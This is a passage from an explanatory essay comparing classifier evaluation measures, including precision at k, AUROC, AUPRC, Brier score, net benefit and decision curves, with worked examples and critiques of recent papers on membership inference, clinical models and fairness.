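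precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. On CIFAR-10, the new attack found 8.4 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. If half the population are members, its precision is 99 percent. If one in ten are, precision falls to 90 percent, and if one in a hundred are, it falls to 46 percent. Reporting the two rates lets each reader put in their own base rate.

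Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, use the same formula to criticise the norm. They object that a low false-positive rate doesn't make accusations reliable when members are rare, so they require a precision of at least 95 percent at an assumed base rate of 10 percent. At that level, they argue, people whom an attack identifies can't plausibly deny being in the data. The new attack would miss this target at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. At 0.001 percent its precision would exceed 99 percent, but it would find only 2.2 percent of members. The two sides disagree about how to summarise an attack's most confident claims, but neither thinks average accuracy is an adequate substitute.

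### How well the norm has held

Jebreel and colleagues describe a recent consensus on using the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, and other recent papers support this. *BudgetLeak* (2025) reports the rate at 0.1 percent false positives and calls the measure widely used. *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the stringent test on which one family of attacks still trails another. *LeakBoost* (Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) presents its main result as a gain in both AUROC and the true-positive rate at 1 percent false positives. *DIME* (2026) also uses 1 percent, on the grounds that an attacker may need to defend each claim individually.

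The new measure has supplemented the older ones more than it has replaced them. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (October 2026) reports it alongside accuracy and AUROC. *AutoMIA* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure and reports the true-positive rate at 5 percent false positives only in an appendix.

A false-positive rate of 5 percent falls within the range, 3 to 40 percent, that Carlini and colleagues had dismissed as too high to be meaningful in practice. If one person in ten is a member, even an attack that finds every member has a precision of only 69 percent at that rate. A paper can therefore formally follow the norm but show little about whether an attack can identify anyone with confidence.

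Some uses of these attacks call for a different measure. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, make the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate their primary standard for privacy audits. But a copyright owner who wants to find every work of theirs in a training set would rather check some false alarms than miss a work. For this purpose, Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack misses very few members, such as 0.1 percent, and measure the share of non-members that it rules out. They reserve balanced accuracy for cases where the two kinds of error are about equally serious.

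An attack that is good at ruling cases out, like the one with 60 percent balanced accuracy, might work well for copyright screening even though its top picks are useless. Judging an attack by its top picks therefore suits an auditor who wants to know whether anyone can be identified with confidence, but not a copyright owner who needs a complete list.

### When k is uncertain

Organisations rarely know their exact capacity when they choose a model, because budgets change and staff leave. In the example at the start of this section, the two models were equally good for an organisation that could act on 50 cases. If its capacity grew to 110, the first model would find about 44 positives and the second would find all 100. An organisation whose capacity might grow therefore has a reason to care how a model ranks cases below the fiftieth.

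Flores and colleagues list AUROC, with reservations, among the measures for selection with an uncertain k. AUROC is an average over k because it is a rescaled sum of the true-positive counts in the top one, the top two and so on, up to all cases but the last. For the ten loan applicants, the sum is 30 for model A and 28 for model B. Subtracting 10 from each sum and dividing by 25, the number of pairs of one repayer and one defaulter, gives AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.72.

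AUROC is an average that gives every list length the same weight, which suits hardly any organisation. If an organisation has 10,000 cases and will be able to handle between 50 and 200 of them, the plausible list lengths make up only 1.5 percent of those that AUROC includes.

A better answer is to report precision at k for each plausible k. For the two loan models, the results are:

| Loans funded | Model A | Model B |
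|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 50% |

The lender doesn't need to know k exactly to use this table. Model B is at least as good for up to four loans, and model A is better for five or six. For privacy attacks, Carlini and colleagues similarly encourage researchers always to publish the full curve of true-positive against false-positive rates, on a logarithmic scale that makes the lowest rates visible. They treat the figure at a single rate as an optional summary.

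Schneider and colleagues instead average precision at k over a range of k, giving more weight to the more plausible values. In their experiments, they gave the most weight to selecting the top 1 percent of cases. They fixed the weights before seeing any results, and the average still agreed fairly well with selection performance when the weights were badly wrong. But they warn that someone could choose the weights to favour a particular model without readers noticing. Someone could do the same with a single k, so it helps to fix the range of k in advance and publish the whole curve of precision at k.

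If the curves cross within the plausible range, the evaluator has to decide how likely each k is and what to average. Suppose the lender is equally likely to fund any number of loans from two to six. Model B then has the higher average precision, 77 percent against 68 percent, but both models average 2.8 repaid loans. Precision and the number of true positives rank models identically only when k is fixed, because averaging precision across different values of k gives each success more weight on a short list than on a long one. If every repaid loan is worth the same to the lender, the number repaid is the better quantity to average, and the two models tie.

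## The case for judging every prediction

Precision at k doesn't fit tasks that require a separate decision on every case, such as whether to operate on a particular patient, because nothing in them corresponds to k. Flores and colleagues call such decisions independent and regard them as the most common use of classifiers. They want evaluators to judge a model used for such decisions on all its predictions.

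Precision at k also doesn't account for positives below the cutoff. In the 100-case example, the top ten cases contain nine positives and the other 90 contain 41. Precision at 10 would still be 90 percent if the other 90 contained only one. Recall at 10 reflects how many positives fall below the cutoff, but not whether the model ranks them just below it or at the bottom.

How much this matters depends on what happens to the unselected cases. If they are compounds that a laboratory can't afford to test, the laboratory can return to them later. But if they are patients whom a clinic sends home because of a low score, the 41 positives among them are missed diagnoses.

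Evaluators also often choose a model before they know what threshold people will use for independent decisions. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds between 5 and 40 percent for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. A measure tied to one cutoff can't show how a model performs across that range.

### Accuracy, the Brier score and AUROC as costs

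Flores and colleagues compare overall measures by working out what each assumes about the cost of errors. A false positive again costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c, so the cost per case is

cost(c) = [c × FP + (1 − c) × FN] / number of cases

The value of c also determines the best threshold. Acting on a case that has probability p of being positive has an expected loss of (1 − p)c, and not acting has an expected loss of p(1 − c), so acting is better when p is above c. Someone who considers a missed positive four times as bad as a false positive has a c of 0.2, and should act when the probability is above 20 percent.

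In the 100-case example, the model's probabilities are 0.90 for ten cases, 0.55 for 40 and 0.38 for 50. The best decisions and their costs are:

| Value of c | Cases acted on | False positives | False negatives | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.38 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0.50c |
| 0.38 to 0.55 | 50 | 19 | 19 | 0.19 |
| 0.55 to 0.90 | 10 | 1 | 41 | 0.41 − 0.40c |
| Above 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.50(1 − c) |

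Accuracy depends on the cost at a single value of c, the one at which both errors are equally bad:

accuracy = 1 − 2 × cost(0.5)

The cost there is 0.19, so accuracy is 0.62, the same as from counting correct predictions.

The Brier score covers every value of c from 0 to 1 and gives them all equal weight:

Brier score = 2 × average of cost(c)

The average over the table is 0.113, and twice that is 0.226, the Brier score calculated earlier. (The theorem in the main text of Flores and colleagues' paper leaves out the factor of 2, but the proof in the appendix includes it.) Log loss combines the same costs but gives more weight to values of c near 0 and 1, where one kind of error is far worse than the other.

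For a calibrated model, AUROC is also an average of costs:

AUROC = 1 − [average of cost(s) over all cases] / [2 × base rate × (1 − base rate)]

Here s is the score the model gives each case. The loss is 0.05 at a score of 0.90, and 0.19 at both 0.55 and 0.38. The average loss over the 100 cases is 0.176. Dividing this by 0.5 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.648, which matches the AUROC from counting pairs.

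The statistician David Hand criticised this property of AUROC in 2009. The values of c in the average are the model's own scores, so the weight given to each kind of error depends on the model. In the example, half the weight falls on c = 0.38 because half the cases have that score. Suppose a second calibrated model gives half of the same 100 cases a score of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. Its AUROC is 0.80, but it averages over c = 0.8 and c = 0.2. The two AUROCs therefore give different weight to a missed positive, although the harm of missing a tumour doesn't depend on which model a hospital uses.

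Van Calster and colleagues defend AUROC as a measure of how well the scores separate positives from negatives, not of how serious each kind of error is. It is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, whether or not the model is calibrated. This defense answers Hand's criticism only if nobody uses AUROC to decide whether a model is good enough to guide a decision, and Van Calster and colleagues agree that no AUROC value makes a model useful.

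### Proper scoring is easier to defend than accuracy

Statisticians call a measure proper if no model can be expected to score better than one that predicts the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other set of probabilities is expected to score worse. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper.

Distorting the probabilities in the 100-case example to 0.99, 0.80 and 0.10 worsens the Brier score but leaves accuracy and the ranking unchanged. The distortion matters to someone with a c of 0.2. With the original probabilities, this person acts on all 100 cases and makes 50 false positives, for a total loss of 50 × 0.2 = 10. With the distorted ones, the bottom 50 cases fall below the threshold, so the person makes 19 false positives and 19 false negatives, for a total loss of 19 × 0.2 + 19 × 0.8 = 19.

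The Brier score penalizes distorted probabilities even when the distortion leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. This penalty is justified when people act on the stated probabilities, but irrelevant when they only use the ranking, for example to pick the top ten cases.

Accuracy is a good measure if false positives and false negatives are equally bad, as they might be for a program that sorts photographs into two albums, but in medicine they rarely are. ADNEX's usual threshold of 10 percent implies that missing a malignant tumour is as bad as performing nine unnecessary advanced operations. At this threshold, the model made 164 false positives and 20 false negatives among 894 women. Its accuracy was 79 percent, and at that ratio its errors were as bad as 164 + 9 × 20 = 344 unnecessary operations.

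A rival model with only 64 false positives but 60 false negatives would have a higher accuracy, at 86 percent. But if each missed tumour counts as nine unnecessary operations, its errors would be as bad as 604 unnecessary operations. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery, which requires no model, would mean 460 unnecessary operations and no missed tumours. Choosing the model with the higher accuracy would therefore be worse than using no model.

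Van Calster and colleagues found something similar when they corrected ADNEX's real probabilities. The model had underestimated risk in this group, where 23 percent more tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. After the correction, every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy and most other summaries of the yes-or-no classifications became markedly worse. At the 10 percent threshold, the corrected model caught more malignant tumours and raised more false alarms. Missing a malignant tumour is much worse than raising a false alarm, so the fall in accuracy is no reason to reject the correction. The improvement in the proper measures is weaker evidence, because the researchers apparently fitted the correction to the same women they tested it on.

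Even critics of AUROC sometimes treat accuracy as the neutral standard. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024) objects that a well-known critique of AUROC used accuracy as its gold standard.

The case for proper scoring is strongest when people act on probabilities and the evaluator doesn't know their thresholds. But the Brier score also counts thresholds that nobody would use (the next section covers ways to restrict the range). Good probabilities also don't guarantee good outcomes. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who are predicted to do badly, those patients may do badly because they weren't treated, which makes the prediction look correct. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, and show that a model can have good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients.

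### Which measures researchers report

Flores and colleagues' survey of 2,610 papers suggests that researchers mostly use the measure with the weaker justification. The survey used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, to identify papers with binary classifiers from their text and record the measures in a fixed format. Among these papers, 55.8 percent at ICML and 61.3 percent at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health, 33.6 percent reported accuracy and 78.8 percent reported AUROC. Proper scores appeared in fewer than 15 percent of papers, and in fewer than 5 percent at ICML.

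The figures for accuracy and AUROC are probably about right. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, confirmed the overall pattern, and the researchers found good reporting of both measures when they checked a handful of papers by hand. But Sonnet reread only the papers in which Haiku had found a binary classifier, so it couldn't catch any classifiers that Haiku had missed.

The low figure for proper scores is less certain. Haiku was instructed to look for the Brier score, log loss and net benefit, but these were not on the form's list of permitted entries by name. The list did include mean squared error, which is the same calculation as the Brier score when the predictions are probabilities, and cross-entropy, another name for log loss. Researchers often use both to train models rather than evaluate them, and the hand check found one such ambiguous case.

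Neither the instructions nor the form included precision at k. Flores and colleagues report that "top-K metrics" are among the dominant ones, but they count AUROC as a top-K metric, so the survey doesn't show how often researchers judge models by their top picks.

The survey also gives little support to the claim that most decisions are independent. Sonnet's answers suggested that they overwhelmingly are, but the researchers report no figure and left the type of decision out of their summary because judging it required more complex reasoning.

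### Groups with different base rates

Another argument against measures that favour the top of the ranking is that they can favour some groups of people over others. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Evaluators usually estimate this area as average precision, the mean of the precision at each positive's place in the ranking.

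McDermott and colleagues first show how AUPRC differs from AUROC. In both formulas, the average is over the scores s of the positive cases:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(s)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of [FPR(s) / share of all cases that score above s]

FPR(s) is the false-positive rate when the threshold is s. Few cases score above s near the top of the ranking, so dividing by their share gives more weight to false positives there.

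As a result, correcting a mistake high in the ranking raises AUPRC more than correcting one lower down. A mistake here is a negative ranked immediately above a positive, and correcting it means swapping the two. In the earlier example of ten loan applicants, model A ranks the five repayers 1st, 3rd, 4th, 5th and 7th. Swapping the 2nd and 3rd applicants raises AUROC by 0.04, and so does swapping the 6th and 7th. But the first swap raises average precision from 0.79 to 0.85, while the second raises it only to 0.81.

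The fairness theorem concerns two groups, one with a much lower base rate, and a model calibrated for that group. As that group's base rate approaches zero, the single correction that would raise AUPRC most becomes almost certain to involve two members of the other group. This is because a calibrated model can give few high scores to a group with few positives. If 1 percent of a group are positive, at most 2 percent of its members can have a score above 0.5. Almost all the mistakes among the highest scores, which affect AUPRC most, are then in the other group.

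To see how this might affect model development, McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5 and 1 percent and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. In one version, each group had 200 members, and they made 50 corrections in a row, always choosing the one that most improved the measure. In a more realistic version with 100 members per group, they shuffled nearby scores at random, kept the best of 15 shuffles, and repeated this 25 times. They ran both versions on 20 simulated datasets.

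Optimising AUROC improved results for both groups about equally, but optimising AUPRC improved them much more for the group with the higher base rate. In the shuffling version, optimising AUPRC also lowered the other group's AUROC. However, the groups were tiny. At a base rate of 1 percent, a group of 100 has one positive, so its AUROC depends on where that one case ranks.

The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers trained models on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, passing the bar exam and death in intensive care. They split each dataset by sex and by race, and tested in each of the eight resulting comparisons whether choosing models by AUPRC favoured the group with the higher base rate more than choosing by AUROC did. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the expected effect appeared where the base rates differed more. Across all eight,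 the rank correlation between the ratio of base rates and the size of the effect was 0.905 (p = 0.002). But the comparisons come from only four datasets, and the largest ratio was 2.8, compared with 5 in the simulations.

The theorem applies to AUPRC, not precision at k. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes precision at k only if the cutoff falls between them. A group with few positives has few members near a high cutoff, so the same bias seems likely, but McDermott and colleagues don't prove or test this.

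They also accept that some tasks call for a measure that favours the most confident predictions. They recommend AUPRC for choosing molecules to send to expensive trials, where false positives are costly and fairness between groups isn't a concern. They recommend AUROC when the classifier's use is unknown, when missed positives are especially harmful, or when an organisation has to share scarce help fairly between groups.

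The last of these recommendations is the least convincing. By their own account, sharing help fairly requires ranking the people at highest risk correctly within each group. AUROC gives no extra weight to those people, and it doesn't separate the groups. Recall at k within each group would measure this more directly.

No direct reply to the theorem seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. McDermott and colleagues also wanted to refute the broader claim that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare, which they had found in 424 papers, 167 of which cited no source for it. Researchers still make this claim. *VAE-Inf* (2026), for example, argues that the many negatives can dominate AUROC.

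Other recent papers tie their preference to a particular use. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for tasks that must limit the share of false positives among the flagged cases. When positives are rare, that share can be high even if the false-positive rate is low. This is compatible with McDermott and colleagues' advice. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compares methods for predicting connections in a network, finds that AUROC and AUPRC often rank them differently on imbalanced data, and recommends AUPRC as the first choice. The disagreement shows that the choice of measure matters, but it doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

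AUPRC is also a poor way to compare a model's performance between groups. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which average precision falls from 0.918 to 0.463 when the base rate drops from 50 to 5 percent, although the model separates positives from negatives equally well in both cases. The model would therefore appear to perform much worse on a group with a lower proportion of positives.

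A model can have a high overall AUROC while its false-negative rate or calibration differs sharply between groups of patients, according to *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical models. Calculating AUROC separately for each group doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains that measures calculated within groups can't show whether the model ranks members of one group fairly against members of another. That comparison determines who gets a place when both groups compete for the same ones.

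## The case for starting from the costs of the decision

People who hold a third view choose a measure only after establishing what someone will do with the predictions, how many cases that person can act on, and how bad each kind of error is. They don't accept precision at k as a default because it takes the length of the list as given, or the Brier score because it gives equal weight to every ratio of how bad a false positive is to how bad a false negative is. On this view, neither precision at the top nor overall accuracy is the right measure in general, and which of two models is better can depend on who will use it.

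### Two models, two list lengths

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are positive. Model A has 45 positives in its top 50 and ranks the other 950 cases at random. Since 55 of those are positive, its next 150 picks contain about 9 positives on average, which brings its top 200 to about 54. Model B has only 35 positives in its top 50, but 90 in its top 200.

| Cases flagged | Positives found | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
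|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's top 50 | 45 | 90% | 45% | 94% |
| B's top 50 | 35 | 70% | 35% | 92% |
| A's top 200 | 54 | 27% | 54% | 81% |
| B's top 200 | 90 | 45% | 90% | 88% |
| None | 0 | – | 0% | 90% |

An organisation that must select exactly 50 cases should use A, and one that must select exactly 200 should use B. All three measures support both choices. AUROC does not depend on the number selected and is higher for B, at 0.90 versus 0.72 if B's order is random within its top 50, next 150 and last 800.

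Accuracy is a poor guide to whether to act at all. Flagging nobody is 90 percent accurate, while flagging B's 200 picks is 88 percent accurate, even though those picks include nine-tenths of the positives.

An organisation that can choose the length of its list has a harder decision, between A's 50 picks and B's 200. B's list has 45 more true positives and 105 more false positives. Whether it is better depends on how much benefit each true positive brings and how much harm each false positive does.

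### Net benefit

Net benefit puts both on one scale, with true positives as the unit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases, and t is the lowest probability of being positive at which acting is worthwhile. This t equals the c of earlier sections, where false positives are weighted by c and false negatives by 1 − c. Each false positive cancels out t/(1 − t) of a true positive. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 percent. For him, each unnecessary biopsy cancels out a quarter of a true positive.

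For the two models, net benefit per 1,000 cases is:

| t | A's top 50 | B's top 50 | A's top 200 | B's top 200 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 34 | 46 | 84 | 53 |
| 0.10 | 44 | 33 | 37 | 78 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 44 | 31 | 17 | 63 | −125 |
| 0.30 | 43 | 29 | −9 | 43 | −286 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 20 | −93 | −20 | −800 |
| 0.80 | 25 | −25 | −532 | −350 | −3,500 |

Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. At t = 0.20, B's 200 picks are worth as much as finding about 63 positives with no false positives. At t = 0.50, they are worth less than flagging nobody. Accuracy equals the share of negatives plus the net benefit at t = 0.50, so B's accuracy is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, below the 0.90 from flagging nobody.

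A's 50 picks and B's 200 are equally good when 45 − 5w = 90 − 110w, where w = t/(1 − t). Solving this gives w = 3/7, or t = 0.30. B's longer list is therefore better for someone who would act on a 20 percent chance, and A's shorter list is better for someone who needs a 50 percent chance.

Net benefit also has a simple relation to precision. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, writes it as

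net benefit = share of cases flagged × (precision − t)/(1 − t)

A list is therefore better than doing nothing exactly when its precision exceeds t. The size of the benefit depends on both the margin and the length of the list. At t = 0.20, B's list is worth more than A's, because B's precision exceeds t by 25 percentage points on 20 percent of the cases, while A's exceeds it by 70 points on only 5 percent.

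### Average and marginal precision

Precision at k is an average over all k picks, but someone deciding whether to lengthen a list needs the precision of the additional picks. This marginal precision is the number of positives added divided by the number of cases added. Extending B's list from 50 picks to 200 adds 55 positives in 150 cases, a marginal precision of 37 percent, although the precision of the full 200-pick list is 45 percent.

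The difference can lead to a bad decision. If t is 0.40, acting on all 200 of B's picks, which have a precision of 45 percent, is better than doing nothing and gives a net benefit of 17 per 1,000. But stopping after the first 50 gives a net benefit of 25 per 1,000, because fewer than 40 percent of the next 150 picks are positive.

An even higher average can hide the same problem. The earlier model that recognised one telltale feature has 70 percent precision at 200, but only 45 percent of its second hundred picks are positive. If t is 0.50, acting on those picks does more harm than good.

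The rule for single decisions, to act when the probability of a positive is above t, also shows where to stop. If the next case in the ranking has a probability p of being positive, the expected change in net benefit from acting on it, in units of one true positive, is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is above t, so the rule is to continue down the ranking while the next case's probability exceeds t.

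The rule requires calibrated probabilities. If a model assigns a probability of 0.10 to cases that are positive 30 percent of the time, a user with a threshold t of 0.20 will stop too early, however good the ranking is. An evaluator who doesn't trust the probabilities can estimate marginal precision directly by counting positives in successive blocks of the ranking, though small blocks make the estimate noisy.

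When capacity is limited, the list should end at the capacity limit or the last case worth acting on, whichever comes first. Flores and colleagues note that using top-k measures means assuming that more than k cases would benefit from selection. That assumption fails for a clinic with 200 places that uses model B and a t of 0.40. Only 50 cases are worth acting on, so the clinic would do better to leave the other 150 places empty.

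### Decision curves

The table of net benefits covers six values of t. A decision curve covers a continuous range. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), because measures of accuracy ignored the clinical consequences of a prediction, while a full decision analysis often required data beyond those used to test the model. The procedure is:

1. Choose the range of t that reasonable users might hold, before looking at any results.
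2. For one value of t in that range, flag every case to which the model gives a probability of at least t.
3. Count the true and false positives and calculate net benefit with the same t.
4. Calculate net benefit at that t for acting on everyone, and set it to zero for acting on no one.
5. Repeat for the other values of t, and plot net benefit against t.

The threshold t determines both which cases the model flags and how much weight a false positive carries. A model with poorly calibrated probabilities therefore has a lower curve, even if its ranking is perfect.

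Suppose that models A and B both give calibrated probabilities for 1,000 cases. A gives 0.90 to its top 50 and 0.058 to the rest. B gives 0.70 to its top 50, 0.37 to the next 150 and 0.0125 to the rest. At t = 0.20, A flags 50 cases and has a net benefit of 44 per 1,000, while B flags 200 and has a net benefit of 63. Their net benefit curves cross at t = 0.30. B flags only its top 50 once t passes 0.37, and A's curve stays above B's until t reaches 0.90, where A's top 50 are no longer worth acting on. At t = 0.05, A flags all 1,000 cases, because it gives the other 950 the same probability and that probability is above t. B still rules out 800 cases, and its net benefit is 84, compared with 53 for A.

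It can be harder for a model to outperform acting on everyone than acting on no one. Hoessly shows that a model outperforms acting on everyone exactly when the share of positives among the cases it leaves unflagged is below t. A model that overstates risk tends to do worse than acting on no one, because it flags cases that don't warrant action, while one that understates risk tends to do worse than acting on everyone. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) cites a real prostate cancer model that understated risk and did worse than biopsying every man at elevated risk.

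Their own worked example is also about prostate biopsies. Doctors usually advise a biopsy for men with a raised level of a certain protein in the blood, but in the example only 10 percent of these men have an aggressive cancer. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a t of 10 percent. At that value, using the hypothetical model instead of giving everyone a biopsy avoids about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men, without missing more cancers on balance. A biopsy for everyone is the better policy only when t is below 2 or 3 percent. The curve stops at 20 percent because Vickers and colleagues think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

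The practical gain from using a model can be small. In *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026), the two best methods on one dataset reached a net benefit of at most about 0.020, equivalent to correctly choosing 20 more patients per 1,000 for treatment without treating any more patients unnecessarily. On two other datasets, the net benefit curves gave little support for using any of the models.

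Researchers don't always restrict the range of thresholds as the method requires. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* plots net benefit for thresholds from 0 to 0.95. At 0.95, one unnecessary invasive examination would cancel 19 correct referrals, which is hard to defend. The study also reports results per 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5 to 30 percent, which are more useful.

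Vickers and colleagues also warn against using the curve to choose the threshold t. If a model does well only at thresholds between 30 and 40 percent, that doesn't mean patients should wait for a 30 percent risk before accepting treatment. The harms determine the threshold, and the curve then shows whether the model helps at that threshold.

There is some disagreement about how statistical uncertainty should affect the decision. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker who has to choose now should take the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not the difference is significant, just as someone hurrying home should take the bus route with the shorter average time. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) adds that if net benefit is too uncertain, it may be better to collect more data before changing current practice. This seems right wherever switching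 models is expensive or hard to undo.

### Two questions that sort the measures

Flores and colleagues generalise the approach. They group common measures by whether decisions are independent or linked by a quota, and by whether the evaluator knows the threshold when choosing the model.

| | Independent decisions | Decisions tied by a quota |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | Net benefit, accuracy | Precision at k, recall at k |
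| Threshold uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUROC, area under the precision-recall curve |

In the table's right-hand column, knowing the threshold means knowing k. Accuracy is the right measure for its cell only when false positives and false negatives are equally bad. Flores and colleagues place most real decisions in the lower left cell.

The table explains much of the dispute between the two previous views. Defenders of precision at k usually have a fixed quota in mind, while defenders of the Brier score are usually thinking of a series of separate decisions with unknown costs, so both can be right about their own case.

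But many tasks don't fit a single cell. A quota is often a ceiling, as with the clinic that had 200 places but only 50 cases worth acting on. An evaluator for such a clinic needs both k and t, and should calculate net benefit for lists of up to k cases. The entries for uncertain thresholds are also cruder than they need to be, since an evaluator can usually rule out most of the list lengths and cost ratios they include.

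### Averaging over plausible costs only

Assel and colleagues criticised the Brier score in 2017 for including cost ratios that no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism but keep the averaging, and restrict it to a range from a to b:

bounded Brier score = [mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (b − a)

Here y is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, s is the model's probability, and "clip" raises any value below a to a and lowers any value above b to b. The result is twice the average cost per case over values of c from a to b, just as the ordinary Brier score is twice the average over all values of c.

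In the 100-case example, the model gave probabilities of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.38, and a distorted version gave 0.99, 0.80 and 0.10. If every plausible c lies between 0.40 and 0.50, clipping turns both sets into 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40. Both versions then have a bounded score of 0.38, because they lead everyone in that range to the same decisions. If the plausible range is 0.05 to 0.20, the distortion raises the score from 0.125 to 0.278, because people whose c is between 0.10 and 0.20 would wrongly leave the bottom 50 cases alone.

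Flores and colleagues object to averaging net benefit over the range instead, because its unit changes from person to person. Suppose two patients agree about how bad an untreated cancer would be, but one finds the side effects of treatment harder to live with. That patient has a higher c and gains less from a successful treatment. Net benefit counts a true positive as 1 for both patients, while the cost scale counts it as 1 − c, so the cost scale is the better one to average. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage depends on assuming that the burden of treatment is the same whether or not the patient turns out to be positive, and that everyone agrees on the harm of a missed case.

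Their evidence is a simulation and a case study. In the simulation, which follows Assel and colleagues, 20 percent of cases are positive. Of the eight options compared, a highly specific test has the best ordinary Brier score, at 0.14. A highly sensitive test scores 0.41, which is worse than calling everyone negative. At t = 0.05, however, the sensitive test has the higher net benefit, 0.17 against 0.10. Its bounded score for the range 0.05 to 0.20 is also better, at 0.12 against 0.18. The bounded score ranks the eight options in nearly the same order as net benefit at t = 0.05.

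However, one row of the results contains an error. The model labelled "well calibrated" has a Brier score of 0.17, but no calibrated model can score worse than 0.16, which is the score for giving everyone a probability of 0.20. The comparison between the sensitive and specific tests is unaffected, but the error means the simulation can't show how the bounded score treats good calibration.

The case study concerns tamoxifen, which some women take to prevent breast cancer. Guidelines disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before she takes it, proposing thresholds from 1.66 to 3 percent. Flores and colleagues compared three ordinary models with a fourth that they adapted during training to a threshold of 2 percent. The adapted model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but the best bounded score over the disputed range, 0.000545 against 0.000662.

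This shows that restricting the range can reverse the choice of model. It is weaker evidence that the adapted model is good, because the developers had tuned it to a threshold inside the range on which they then judged it, and the three ordinary models it was compared with were poor. The reported scores appear to be totals over the range, not divided by b − a. On that scale, giving the drug to every woman would score no more than 0.000624, which is better than all three ordinary models. A decision curve would include that comparison, but the published table of scores doesn't.

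Schneider and colleagues make a similar proposal, called prior-weighted utility. They weight the costs by a smooth distribution instead of weighting every cost between two limits equally. For yes-or-no decisions, the distribution peaks at c = 0.10. Nine-tenths of its weight lies between 0.033 and 0.364, where a missed positive counts for between 29 and 1.7 times as much as a false positive. For selection tasks, the same construction gives the weighted average of precision at k described earlier.

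The two groups disagree about how much an evaluator can know. Flores and colleagues argue that experts can usually name the lowest and highest plausible costs, but can't say how tightly their beliefs cluster around a typical value, which a smooth distribution requires. Schneider and colleagues reply, in effect, that a rough distribution is good enough, and suggest checking its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles against realistic situations. Using a range also has an odd effect, because costs just outside its limits get no weight. The choice probably matters little if both methods rank the models in the same order.

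Schneider and colleagues also ranked ten models on five datasets, both by this score and by the cost of actual yes-or-no decisions. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The median tau for their score was between 0.58 and 0.80, and on every dataset it was 0.07 to 0.16 higher than for the Brier score. But they drew the decision costs from the same distribution that their score uses, which gave it an advantage. The Brier score's median tau, between 0.45 and 0.72, also suggests that it is a tolerable substitute for their score in this kind of decision.

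The corresponding score for selection tasks was less reliable. Its median tau with precision at k was 1.00 on one dataset but −0.11 on another, even though the values of k again came from the score's own distribution.

Better evidence comes from tests whose costs were not taken from the score's own assumptions. When Schneider and colleagues moved the peak of the cost distribution from 0.10 to 0.50 or 0.90 but left the score unchanged, the agreement fell only slightly. In a study of credit applications, each customer had a different cost, based on the size of the loan and the lost profit. Averaged over two datasets, the score for yes-or-no decisions matched the lender's results better than any standard measure, although its assumed costs were clearly wrong for one dataset. In a study of lending from a fixed budget, the score for selection came second.

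Their third case study is inconclusive. It used a single month of data on forecasts for a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead and pays a penalty if it produces too much or too little. The two scores they proposed had the highest median tau, 0.16, but the intervals ran from −0.16 to 0.38 and from −0.11 to 0.42.

### Disputed costs

The obvious objection to starting from costs is that people disagree about them and may be unwilling to state them. An evaluator who has to say how many unnecessary operations are as bad as one missed tumour may prefer a measure that doesn't require that judgment.

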